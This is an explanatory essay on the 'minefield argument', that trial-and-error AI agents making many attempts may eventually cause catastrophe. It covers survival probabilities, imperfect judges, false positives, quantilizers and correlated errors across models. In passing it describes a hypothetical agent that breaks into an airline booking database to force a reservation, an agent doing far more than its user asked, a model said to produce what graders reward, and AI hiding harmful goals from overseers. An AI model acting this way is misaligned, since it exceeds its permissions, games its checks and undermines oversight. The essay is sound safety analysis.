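# Trial-and-error search over many attempts as a source of AI danger: the minefield argument and its limits

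## What is the minefield argument?

The minefield argument in AI safety is that a system that works by trial and error will eventually cause serious harm if it cannot reliably tell safe actions from disastrous ones. Such a system acts, looks at the result and acts again, perhaps many times. It is like a person walking at random through a minefield, who will eventually step on a mine. The system could cause harm even if the person who set the task asked for something ordinary and the system was only trying to do that.

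Trial and error is an old method in AI. The cognitive psychologists Son and Xu (2026), in *Button‑pushing explorers*, explain it through neural networks that learned to play Atari 2600 video games without knowing the rules. A network moved, jumped or shot, and observed what changed. Actions that gained points became more likely in similar situations, and actions that lost a life became less likely. Early networks failed at Montezuma's Revenge because a player has to climb ladders, avoid obstacles and fetch keys before scoring. In 2016 Google DeepMind did much better on it by also rewarding its network for reaching parts of the game it had not seen before. Exploring this way is harmless inside a game, because a network that loses a life can start again. The minefield argument concerns the use of the same method where starting again may not be possible.

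### Agents, attempts and judges

An AI agent is an AI system that can act to reach a goal, rather than only answer questions as a chatbot does. In an example from Scientific American, the user supplies a destination, a date and a credit card number, and the agent books a plane ticket. A typical agent consists of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and tools for searching files, running commands or contacting other services. According to *How Claude Code works*, a guide by the AI company Anthropic to its programming agent, the agent gathers information, takes an action, checks the result and repeats the cycle until it has finished the task.

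A programmer whose log-in code is broken might tell the agent to fix the failing tests, which are small programs that run parts of the code and check the answers. In the walk-through in Anthropic's *Agent loop*, the agent runs the tests and gets three failures. It opens the faulty file and the test file, edits the faulty file, and runs the tests again. All three pass, and it reports that it has finished. On a harder bug, the first edit fails, so the agent reads the new error message, tries another edit, and repeats the process.

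An *attempt* is one action, or a short series of actions, that a system carries out to see whether it works. In the log-in example, the edit and the second run of the tests make up one attempt. Opening the files beforehand does not count, because the agent is only reading them.

In the example, the language model that writes the edits is the *generator*, the part of a system that proposes candidate actions or answers. The tests are the *judge*, which decides which candidates the system accepts or carries out. A judge can also be a person, a second model, or the system itself reviewing its own work. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes an arrangement in which the user sets a target, such as a score of at least 90 on a tool that rates web pages, and a limit of five tries. Whenever the working model is about to stop, an evaluator model checks whether the target has been met and sends the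 working model back to work if it hasn't. In another arrangement, several agents try three fixes for the same bug in parallel, and a separate judge looks for faults in each fix.

Whether a judge can prevent harm depends on when it acts. The programmer's tests check an edit after the agent has made it. This is fine for edits, because Claude Code saves a copy of a file before changing it, so the programmer can go back. But a test that runs after a mine has gone off doesn't help the walker, who needs a judge that works before the action. Claude Code has this kind of judge too. In its automatic mode, a classifier, which is a model that sorts actions into risky and acceptable, reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones. The classifier checks whether an action is risky, while the tests check only whether log-in works and would still pass if the agent had deleted the customer records along the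 way.

### The five premises

A *catastrophe* here means harm that is both very large and irreversible. Any lesser harm is an *accident*, even if it costs a company a lot of money.

1. The system makes very many attempts.
2. The chance of catastrophe per attempt is above zero, and it does not shrink fast enough as the attempts go on.
3. No judge reliably stops the bad attempts.
4. One bad attempt can do large harm that nobody can undo.
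5. No earlier warning halts the process.

Therefore the system will, sooner or later, cause a catastrophe.

The easiest premise to grant is that AI systems make many attempts. Anthropic notes that a complex programming task can take dozens of tool calls, and that an agent without limits on turns or spending continues until it finishes. Anthropic also says that larger setups can start hundreds of agents, and its guide gives an example of a routine that looks for bug reports every hour and tries three solutions for each bug. If that routine found one bug an hour, it would make 26,280 attempts a year for a single customer. A short instruction can also lead to far more activity than the user had in mind. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026) describes how Simon Willison, an AI researcher, asked Anthropic's Fable model to find the cause of an unwanted scroll bar in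 a web app. By the time he returned, the model had opened browsers, written its own screenshot tool, built a page to reproduce the bug and set up a local web server to take measurements. It found the bug and did no harm, but he had not asked for most of what it did.

The second premise concerns the *chance per attempt*, or p, which is the probability that one attempt causes a catastrophe. The argument applies only where p is not negligible. For an edit to a log-in page on a laptop, p may be practically zero. The argument also requires that p not fall too quickly. If a system learns from its failures, or its makers improve it, p may fall fast enough that the total risk stays small however long the system runs.

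The minefield argument does not depend on the walker stepping at random. A walker with a fairly good map still has some chance of hitting a mine at each step if the map leaves out some of the mines. Son and Xu hold that today's agents are still "button-pushing explorers", which have to try many actions because they cannot work out a new environment from a few observations as people often can. This description is too strong for the log-in repair, where the agent read the error messages and the code before it changed anything, and its edit was an informed guess. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes the related problem of safe exploration for learning systems, which also starts from actions whose consequences the system does not understand well.

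The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, gives some support to the premise about the judge. According to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report found that no combination of current methods eliminates failures entirely. These failures include invented facts, flawed code and misleading medical advice, so the finding is that judges let some bad output through. It does not follow that they would let through the very worst. A judge could miss many small errors and still catch every action that looks like the start of a disaster, or it could do the reverse.

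Judges that block actions in advance have a further difficulty, because a refusal often leads to another attempt. When Claude Code refuses the agent permission to use a tool, the agent receives a rejection message. Anthropic reports that the agent then typically tries a different approach or says that it cannot proceed. A judge that is right 99 times in 100 may therefore have to assess several versions of the same dangerous idea.

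The fourth premise is about the world in which the system acts. Even an ordinary agent takes some actions that its user can undo and some that its user cannot. The saved copies in Claude Code cover changes to files but not actions on remote systems such as databases or live websites, which Anthropic warns the software cannot roll back. Such actions fall short of what the premise requires. The owner of a database may have a backup, and losing one firm's records, though bad, would be an accident in the sense used here. It is much harder to establish whether a single mistake by a piece of software could do harm on the scale of a catastrophe.

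The argument's last premise is that either the catastrophe comes without smaller accidents before it, or the people in charge fail to act on those accidents in time. In a real minefield, other people stop walking after the first explosion. Similarly, an AI system that caused a string of accidents would presumably alarm its operators well before it caused a catastrophe, and they could switch it off or take away its permissions. Peiris (2026), in *AI Can Chart a Course to Disaster Faster Than Humans Can Notice*, argues that by the time a sequence of steps is plainly dangerous, the model may have gone too far along it. Inside Privacy reports a similar concern from the safety report, that agents' autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure does harm. Both points concern speed within a single run, so they have less force when the warning is an accident that happened last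 month at another company.

The conclusion follows only if all five premises hold. A chess program can examine millions of moves without endangering anyone, because no chess move does irreversible harm. A system that acts twice a year may never make a disastrous attempt. If a judge catches every disastrous candidate in advance, the generator can safely propose anything. And if people reliably stop the system after a small accident, it won't go on to cause a large one.

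The premises are not fully independent. A perfect judge, or a setting where every mistake is reversible, would bring p to zero, so the claims about the judge and about irreversible harm are partly reasons for the claim about p. They are still worth listing separately because people address them in different ways. Engineers can build better judges, and a company can keep backups or withhold permissions.

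All five conditions also have to be true of the same system, in the same place, at the same time. A critic might doubt this most of all. The systems that make the most attempts may well be those that developers run in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer where mistakes do no harm, while anyone who connects an agent to something as dangerous as a power grid has good reason to allow it few actions and watch each one. Evidence of millions of attempts in one place and grave hazards in another therefore doesn't show that any system is in a minefield.

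### Neighbouring arguments

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. The minefield argument concerns harm that occurs when the user is honest and the request is harmless, so screening users would not help. By contrast, in malicious use, such as running a scam or breaking into a network, a person intends the harm, and it makes sense to ask who should have access to the model.

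The safety report treats reliability and loss of control as separate kinds of malfunction, and the minefield argument falls under reliability. Loss of control covers the more familiar fear that an AI system will deliberately pursue harmful goals of its own, perhaps hiding them until people can no longer stop it. Such a system would seek out the mines. Trial and error also plays a part in that fear, but during training, when developers reward whatever behaviour seems to work and the resulting model may have aims that nobody chose. The danger there comes from the model's aims, whereas in the minefield argument it comes from the attempts themselves. Better aims would remove this second danger only if they came with better knowledge of which actions are safe.

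Some cases are borderline. Schneier on Security describes a hypothetical agent whose user wants a seat on a flight. The airline's site lists the flight as sold out, so the agent breaks into the booking database and forces a reservation. The agent breaks in deliberately, as a step towards getting the ticket, but it doesn't aim to harm the airline. If it tried the break-in as another option after the ordinary route had failed, and no judge ruled it out, the case fits the minefield argument, though as an accident rather than a catastrophe.

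The main rival to the minefield argument is the *capability view*, according to which a system's danger depends on how difficult a task it can complete, regardless of how many attempts it makes. On this view, a weak system could keep trying for years without doing grave harm, while a strong enough one might cause such harm on its first attempt.

*Racing through a minefield* (Holden Karnofsky, 2022) uses the minefield image differently, applying it to the companies and governments that build AI. If they move too fast they may cause a catastrophe, and if they move too slowly somebody less cautious may cause one instead. A mine here is the release of a powerful system with dangerous aims of its own, and a single one is big enough to endanger all the racers. The people crossing this minefield can talk to each other, agree to slow down and warn one another about what they have found. They also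 take few steps, each a large decision about whether to release a system. In the minefield argument, the walker is the AI system itself, and its steps are the thousands of small things it tries while doing a job.

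## Does a small risk per attempt become near certainty over many attempts?

Suppose that every attempt carries the same chance of catastrophe, p, and that the outcome of one attempt has no bearing on the next. A single attempt goes safely with probability 1 − p, two in a row with probability (1 − p)², and N in a row with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one catastrophe in N attempts is therefore

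1 − (1 − p)^N

When p is small, this is very close to 1 − e^(−pN), where e is about 2.718. This approximation depends only on the product pN, so a million attempts with a one-in-a-million risk each are about as dangerous as a billion attempts with a one-in-a-billion risk each.

| Attempts | Chance of catastrophe if p is one in a million | Chance of catastrophe if p is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
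| 100,000 | about 10% | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 63% | 0.1% |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 1% |

These values of p are only illustrations. If each attempt had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the bug-fixing routine described earlier, which makes 26,280 attempts a year, would have a 2.6% chance of causing one in its first year. It would take 38 years to make a million attempts. A thousand customers running the same routine would together make that many in two weeks.

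People used this argument about nuclear weapons long before there were AI agents. During the Cold War, the cryptographer Martin Hellman's *Nuclear War* compared nuclear deterrence to Russian roulette. Someone who plays with a 600-chambered revolver can expect to live a hundred times as long as someone with a six-chambered one, but a daily player still has about a 5% chance of dying in the first month and will eventually be shot if they keep playing. Hellman counted every small war, stray missile and false alarm as a pull of the trigger, and the United States had 3,703 low-level false alerts in 1979 and the first half of 1980. He concluded that nuclear war was virtually inevitable within a century.

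The formula assumes that p stays constant over time, that p is the same everywhere, and that attempts fail independently. All three assumptions are doubtful for AI systems, and relaxing them changes the answer in different ways.

### If the risk falls over time

The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022) replies to arguments like Hellman's. Coin flips are independent, but what happens in one political crisis changes the odds in the next. Nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had made it more likely in 1962.

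The same article reports a common answer from campaigners for abolition, that even if we halve the risk every year, we never get to zero. This is true of the yearly risk but misleading about the total. If the risk is 1% this year, 0.5% next year and keeps halving, the yearly risks add up to only 2%. Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb, calculated that if the risk starts at 1% and falls by a fifth each year, the chance of nuclear war ever happening is about 5%.

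If the chance of catastrophe is p₁ on the first attempt, p₂ on the second, and so on, then the chance of never having a catastrophe is the infinite product (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…. This product is above zero exactly when the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite and no single p equals 1. Taking logarithms shows why, because it turns the product into a sum. For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the logarithm of the survival chance is roughly minus the sum of the p values. If that sum grows without limit, the survival chance falls to zero.

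So catastrophe can still become certain if p approaches zero too slowly. Take a system with a 1% chance of catastrophe on its first attempt. If p falls as 1/i², where i is the number of the attempt, the risk is 0.25% on the second attempt and 0.01% on the tenth. The chance that the system ever causes a catastrophe is then about 1.6%, however long it runs. If p falls only as 1/i, the risk is 0.5% on the second attempt and 0.1% on the tenth. The sum of the risks then grows without limit, so catastrophe is eventually certain, but its chance is only about 13% after a million attempts and doesn't reach 50% until roughly 10³⁰ attempts.

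Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, apply the rule to civilisation as a whole. In their model, long-term survival is possible if and only if the cumulative risk is finite. In one example, safety measures cut the risk in proportion to 1/(1 + t)², where t is time, while technology raises it in proportion to (1 + t)^k. With the same safety measures, the cumulative risk is finite if k is below 1 and infinite if k is above 1.

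For AI agents, growth in use can have the same effect as dangerous technology in that example. If developers halve p every year while customers double the number of attempts, the yearly risk stays almost the same.

It is also unclear why p would fall by itself. A model that nobody retrains, and that carries nothing over from one job to the next, is as likely to make a given mistake on its millionth attempt as on its first. For p to fall, somebody has to improve the model, give it a better judge, take away permissions, or stop it after an accident. There is some evidence that risk falls within a single task. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Toby Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail per unit of work as they get further into a task. But these are ordinary failures to finish the job, and the decline he reports is slower than 1/i, so it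 would not keep the sum of the risks finite.

### If some deployments are riskier than others

A *deployment* here is one installation of a system, doing a particular job in a particular place. Suppose that half of all deployments carry no risk of catastrophe, perhaps because they run in a sandbox, and the other half carry a risk of two in a million per attempt. The average risk is still one in a million per attempt. But the chance of catastrophe after a million attempts in a randomly chosen deployment is 43% instead of 63%, and it can never rise above 50%, because half the deployments carry no risk.

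| Attempts in one deployment | p is one in a million everywhere | Half at zero, half at two in a million | p anywhere from zero to two in a million, all values equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 9.1% | 9.4% |
| 1 million | 63% | 43% | 57% |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 50% | 95% |

The average risk per attempt is the same in all three columns. How much the risk varies between deployments hardly matters early on, but it matters a lot later, because by then most of the dangerous deployments have already had a catastrophe and most of those still running are safe.

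In the last column, the chance of getting through N attempts safely eventually falls in proportion to 1/N, so multiplying N by ten divides the chance by about ten. This is a power law, and it falls far more slowly than the exponential curve for a single fixed p. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) derives the result for anything with a constant but unknown failure rate, and shows that it depends on rates arbitrarily close to zero being possible. If every deployment has a p above some fixed minimum, the curve eventually becomes exponential again. Ord also points out that the slower decline doesn't require any deployment to become safer. A deployment's survival is evidence that its p was low all along.

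Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in language models. Earlier researchers had given models many attempts at each of a set of mathematics problems, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on one attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the minefield formula with a correct answer in place of a mine. The chance of still having no solution should therefore fall exponentially. Across the whole set, however, the share of unsolved problems fell only as a power law. (Strictly, the researchers measured the negative logarithm of the solved share, which is nearly the same number once most problems are solved.)

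Schaeffer and colleagues examined 128 of the problems individually and found the exponential curve on each. The power law came from averaging across problems, because a few had such small values of p that they stayed unsolved long after the rest. The researchers proved that, under mild conditions, the average across problems follows a power law k^(−b) if and only if the density of p values near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). When all values are equally likely, b is 1, which is Ord's case. If b is one half, a hundred times as many attempts would cut the unsolved share only tenfold.

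The same pattern appears in data on jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model produce something its makers trained it to refuse. Attackers tried many variations of each of 159 harmful requests on several leading models. A "success" here is a failure of the model's safeguards, so the parallel with the minefield is closer. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Attackers got it to comply with every request within their limit on attempts, so there was no group of requests that it almost always refused, and their success rate rose faster than a power law would allow.

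Unequal risk across deployments makes a catastrophe less likely in any one deployment, but it helps less when there are many deployments. With ten deployments of a million attempts each, drawn from the half-safe mixture, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 99.7%. If the million attempts come from a million different deployments, with one attempt each, the spread makes no difference and the chance is back at 63%. The overall risk depends on the shape of the distribution near zero, which is very hard to observe. With n attempts, Schaeffer and colleagues could not measure a p smaller than about 1/n, so they fitted a curve to that part of the distribution. For catastrophes, every value of p may be too small to measure.

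### If copies share a flaw

Attempts by thousands of copies of the same model are not independent, because if one copy mistakes a certain kind of mine for solid ground, the others do too.

Suppose 1,000 copies each have a one-in-a-million chance of a serious failure on any given day. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is about 0.1% per day and 97% over ten years. If they all share the same flaw and meet the condition that triggers it on the same day, the chance of any failure is one in a million per day, or about 0.4% over ten years, but all 1,000 fail together. The average number of failures is the same in both cases.

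A shared flaw can therefore weaken the minefield argument when a single failure is enough for a catastrophe, because failures that come in rare clusters are less dangerous than failures scattered across many days. But if one failure is only an accident, clustering is worse, because 1,000 simultaneous accidents may together do damage that nobody can repair. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) cites the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading programs with similar rules reacted together and briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value. Prices recovered, so this was an accident in the sense used here, but no single program could have caused it alone.

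Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar result for forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

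How surprising this agreement is depends on how often independent models would agree. The 33% baseline is crude because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that conclusions about excessive agreement can change drastically with the baseline. The baseline matters less for the minefield argument, because the models have all still stepped on the same mine even if they did so only because it was well hidden.

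Shared errors also weaken a standard defence, having several models do the same work and going with the majority. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues with twelve models and 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five programs from different models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

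### Why a fatal loss does not average out

A company whose agent ruins one booking in a thousand can pay for the damage with what it earns on the other 999. Most risk-taking works like this, so the average outcome is a reasonable guide. But it is not a good guide when one loss prevents all later gains.

Suppose a gambler can bet any amount at even odds on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Betting everything on heads at every toss gives the highest average result. The gambler's expected wealth grows by 20% per toss and reaches 38 times the original stake after 20 tosses. But that average comes entirely from the roughly one-in-27,000 chance of winning all 20 tosses and ending with about a million times the stake. In every other case, the gambler ends with nothing. Under the *Kelly criterion*, a rule for making wealth grow as fast as possible over a long series of bets, the gambler stakes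 only 20% of current wealth on each toss. This leaves the gambler 50% richer after a typical run of 12 heads and 8 tails, and no losing streak can reduce their wealth to zero.

The rule does not prove that betting everything is irrational. Someone who valued the millionth dollar as much as the first would accept near-certain ruin for a higher average payoff. Few people value money that way, and it would be a strange way to value a society's survival.

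Limiting an AI agent's *reach*, meaning how much of the world its actions can affect, is the closest equivalent to a gambler making smaller bets. An agent that can damage only one company's files can fail many times without ruining anyone outside that company.

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) make the general case in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They describe ruin as an absorbing barrier, a state from which there is no recovery. They argue that someone who keeps taking small risks of ruin, treating each as a one-off, will eventually be ruined with probability 1. Each risk looks acceptable alone, so the same reasoning justifies taking the next. They conclude that we should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable.

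A small risk per attempt becomes near certainty over many attempts if people keep taking it without reducing it. But if the risk shrinks fast enough, the total can stay low, as in Garwin's sum, where the repeated risks add up to only 5%.

Taleb and colleagues add a second argument, that harm which lasts forever is infinite, so any chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. This is harder to accept, because it would make a one-in-a-trillion chance of ruin exactly as bad as an even chance, and the principle could not help anyone choose between two options that both carry some risk of ruin. Doing without a technology can also carry that risk, if the technology would have prevented some other disaster. Treating the loss as very large but finite still supports a great deal of caution, without leading to these problems.

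They answer the charge of paralysis by limiting the principle to harm that spreads through a whole system. A pedestrian who misjudges the traffic does not cause everyone else to do the same. The earth has survived trillions of natural variations, so they treat the risk from such variations as practically zero. They also defend trial and error where mistakes stay local, which they say is how progress has usually happened. On their view, a failed edit to a log-in page needs no special precaution. An agent's attempt would fall under the principle only if its effects could spread widely and permanently.

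### How long is "eventually"?

In 1960 the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow declared nuclear war within a decade "a mathematical certainty". The decade passed without one, but the risk was not necessarily small, because even a 5% risk every year leaves a 60% chance of ten peaceful years. Snow's claim is an example of how easily people turn an argument about the long run into a forecast with a date. The mathematics gives certainty only in the limit, and Snow had no way of knowing the yearly risk.

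Hellman is stricter in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*. He refuses to use the phrase "the probability of a nuclear war" unless it refers to a specific period, such as a year.

A small risk can take a very long time to become a near certainty. According to The Strategist, a 1% chance of nuclear war in 40 years becomes 99% after 8,000 years. The correct figure for 8,000 years is 87%, and reaching 99% takes about 18,000 years. Nobody can seriously assume that the risk will stay constant over either period.

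The same goes for a claim that AI agents will "eventually" cause a catastrophe. Suppose the world's agents make a billion attempts a day in total, with p constant and the attempts independent. If p is one in a billion, there is a 63% chance of catastrophe on the first day. If p is one in a quadrillion (10¹⁵), the chance is 0.04% a year, and the cumulative chance takes about 2,700 years to reach 63%. To keep the chance below 1% over ten years, p would have to be less than about one in 360 trillion.

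## What happens when a search has a poor judge?

The chance per attempt depends on which actions the generator proposes and which ones the judge approves. In a *generate-and-select search*, the generator produces a batch of candidates, such as twenty possible repairs to a program. The judge scores each candidate, or accepts or rejects it, and the system acts on one that scored well or was accepted.

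If the judge is perfect, more candidates can only help, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good one and the judge will find it. If the judge makes mistakes, a larger batch also brings in more bad candidates that the judge rates highly.

### What more candidates can gain

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 answers per problem from language models. Schaeffer and colleagues later found a power law in these experiments. Pythia-160M, a very small model, solved 0.27% of a set of mathematics problems when it gave one answer to each, and produced at least one right answer for 57% of them when it gave 10,000.

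A system can use those right answers only if something picks them out, as tests can for software. Brown and colleagues gave the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct a set of real bugs from open-source projects and checked its repairs with each project's own tests. The model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one candidate per bug and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with a single candidate.

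The mathematics problems had no such tests, so the researchers tried common substitutes, including a majority vote among the answers and a reward model, which is a model trained to score answers. When they increased the batch from 100 answers per problem to 10,000, the share of problems with a right answer somewhere in the batch rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. But even the selection method that improved most picked a right answer for only 41.41% of problems, up from 40.50%.

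Majority voting fails because a correct answer that the model gives once in a thousand tries cannot win a vote. A judge that reads the reasoning should be able to do better. Brown and colleagues checked 105 worked solutions that reached the right answer to grade-school problems, and found that the reasoning was correct in over 90% of them, even on problems the model rarely got right.

Software tests are imperfect judges too. For 11.3% of the bugs, the tests gave inconsistent results when run repeatedly on the same repair. In a separate set of programming contest problems, the tests for 35 of 122 rejected solutions that the contest data listed as correct. A proof checker, which verifies every step of a formal mathematical proof, comes much closer to a perfect judge, but few tasks outside mathematics have one.

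### When a wrong answer passes the test

A *false positive* is a bad candidate that the judge accepts. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied false positives in short programming tasks by running a longer set of hidden tests on programs that had passed the standard tests. One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A program that turned decimals into whole numbers failed the hidden tests but passed the standard ones, because those contained only whole numbers.

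Generating more programs does not make the tests any better at catching such mistakes. If a fifth of the programs that pass are wrong, a fifth will still be wrong after the model has written a million. This limits accuracy, however much computing is used. Weaker models wrote more wrong programs that passed the tests, so their limits were lower. Even with unlimited attempts, several could not have matched the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model.

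Brown and colleagues found that weak models writing many candidate programs could beat strong models writing one. But they used the same tests to choose the programs and to grade them, so a wrong program that passed the tests counted as a success.

False positives also became more common as the number of candidates per task rose, even though each program was an independent draw from the same model. This happened because most tasks were either easy or hard. The model solved the easy ones within a few tries, so the tasks left after many tries were hard ones, where a program that passed was more likely to be wrong.

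Stroebl and colleagues then used a scoring rule in which a correct program earned one point, a false positive lost four, and giving up scored zero. Even if computing was free, the best policy for all four models they compared was to stop after at most five candidates. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to try at all. The effect came largely from tasks with poor tests, so better tests would remove much of it. False positives rose sharply with the number of candidates in some models and only slowly in others, for reasons the researchers could not identify.

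### Why hard tasks are more dangerous

The same thing can happen with harmful actions. Suppose a system draws candidate actions one at a time and carries out the first one its judge accepts. One candidate in 10,000 is harmful, and the judge accepts 10% of those. It accepts 90% of good candidates and always rejects the rest, which are useless but harmless.

On an easy task, one candidate in 100 is good. Out of a million candidates, 10,000 are good, and the judge would accept 9,000 of them. Another 100 are harmful, and it would accept 10 of them. So about 0.1% of the actions the system carries out are harmful.

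On a hard task, only one candidate in 100,000 is good. A million candidates then include 10 good ones, and the judge would accept 9 of these but still accept 10 harmful ones. About 53% of the system's actions are therefore harmful, even though neither the judge nor the number of harmful candidates has changed.

| Good candidates | Average number of candidates until the judge accepts one | Share of accepted actions that are harmful |
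|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 111 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,100 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 53,000 | 53% |
| None | 100,000 | 100% |

In the last row, the task cannot be done, and only a harmful candidate can pass the judge. A system that keeps searching until a candidate passes will eventually do something harmful.

In general, the ratio of harmful to good actions is

(h × a) / (g × b)

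where h and g are the shares of harmful and good candidates, and a and b are the chances that the judge accepts each kind. If g falls a thousandfold, a has to fall a thousandfold to keep the ratio the same. To make the hard task as safe as the easy one, the judge could wrongly accept only one harmful candidate in 10,000, instead of one in 10.

If every mistake here is a catastrophe, the last column gives the chance of catastrophe per attempt. That chance depends on the task as well as the system, so a record of safe behaviour on easy tasks may be weak evidence of safety on hard ones. A more capable generator proposes good candidates more often, which moves a given task up the table, but people also tend to give more capable systems harder tasks.

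Requiring a second judge with the same error rates to agree with the first would cut the harmful share on the hard task from 53% to 11% if their mistakes were independent. The share would stay at 53% if they made exactly the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found in their comparison of 71 models that different language models often make the same mistakes.

A judge that rejects too many good candidates also causes harm. Stroebl and colleagues treat such rejections as a lesser problem because the system can draw more candidates. This is reasonable for programs that nobody runs until they pass. But if the judge in the example accepted only 9% of good candidates, the harmful share on the easy task would rise from 0.1% to 1.1%, because the longer search would give harmful candidates more chances to get through.

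Limiting the search to 1,000 candidates reduces the system's chance of doing something harmful on the hard task from 53% to about 1%, but the system then gives up and does nothing 98% of the time. The limit has almost no effect on the easy task, because the judge nearly always accepts a candidate well before the thousandth.

These figures assume that harmful candidates are equally common on easy and hard tasks. They may be more common on hard tasks if a system turns to more drastic options after ordinary ones fail, as the hypothetical agent did when it broke into an airline's booking database.

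### Picking the highest score

Many systems use *best-of-N* selection, which draws a fixed number of candidates, N, and takes the one with the highest score. Even with the worst possible judge, this raises the chance of a harmful choice at most N-fold, because the system can pick a harmful candidate only if the batch contains one. If each candidate has a one-in-10,000 chance of being harmful, a batch of 100 has at most a 100-in-10,000, or 1%, chance of containing one.

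The limit is reassuring for a hundred candidates, but it is useless for a million because it allows a harmful choice every time. With that many candidates, a judge that scored harmful ones highest would choose one almost every time.

In 2016 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a more cautious rule, the *quantilizer*. It ranks the candidates by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random. Suppose again that one candidate in 10,000 is harmful, and that q is 1%. Even if every harmful candidate is in the top 1%, they make up only one in 100 of that group. In general, a quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely to choose a harmful candidate as a system that picks at random from all the candidates.

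Picking from the top 1% thus has the same worst case as taking the best of 100. But the quantilizer's worst case does not grow with the size of the search. A system could draw a million candidates and choose at random among the best 10,000, and the risk would still rise at most a hundredfold. The drawback is that it usually passes over the candidate with the highest score, which may be the best one.

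Both guarantees depend on the generator already being fairly safe. If one candidate in 50 is harmful, limiting the increase in the chance of harm to a hundredfold still allows that chance to reach 100%.

The first-accepted rule in the worked example also picks at random, from the candidates that the judge would accept. On the hard task, only one candidate in 53,000 qualifies, so the system chooses from a very small fraction at the top.

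In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014), Stuart Armstrong argued that the very top of a ranking can be especially bad. He imagined an evil superintelligent AI restricted to designing possible future worlds, which people inspect before choosing one. The AI designs a *siren world*, which looks irresistible to the inspectors but hides terrible suffering. Armstrong then argued that the same thing can happen without the AI. If such a world is possible, a thorough enough search of all possible worlds will find it, and the inspectors will choose it even though nobody set out to deceive them.

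He thought that *marketing worlds* were a more likely problem. These worlds score highly because everything in them serves to impress the inspectors, but they may be terrible in other respects. A really good world is unlikely to outscore them, because happy people don't spend their time proclaiming their happiness to a possible observer. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

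One commenter objected that nobody can search through whole universes. Armstrong replied that people might still ask an AI to simulate the results of its plan, then approve or reject the plan after a quick look. The program that turned decimals into whole numbers is a simpler example of a candidate that satisfies the judge without doing the job. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but Armstrong's argument would lead us to expect such behaviour from a system trained to score well with an imperfect judge.

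Armstrong's remedy was to search less hard. He suggested picking at random among all the worlds that seem acceptable, and later endorsed a reader's idea of taking the first one that does. This works if the great majority of options that seem acceptable are good, as in the first row of the table. It fails in the fourth row, where the system also takes the first option that seems acceptable, and more than half of its choices are harmful.

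### Do language models have a judge of their own?

A language model can check its own work, but it's debatable how well. Rafael Harth (2025), in *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3*, argued that human thinking combines a thought generator, which produces the ideas that pop into our heads, with a separate thought assessor, which deliberately checks them. In his view, language models have an excellent generator but no specialised assessor, so they resemble a clever, well-read person who says the first thing that comes to mind.

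He accepted that a generator could do some of the assessor's work. He gave several models a puzzle about seven numbered cards in a circle. An early version of GPT-4 guessed immediately and was wrong. A version from June 2023 wrote out its reasoning and occasionally got the answer. R1, a later model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, checked its conclusions, went back when they failed, and solved the puzzle.

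Harth expected this method to become much harder as chains of reasoning grew longer. He also thought it would work less well where nobody can easily verify the conclusion, as in choosing a research direction, and worst where a problem needs a new concept. He defined artificial general intelligence as AI that can outdo ten years of a smart person's thinking, and thought it was more than 10 years away, perhaps 15. He admitted that his model of the mind had a shaky foundation and that he had made up the numbers on his scale of progress.

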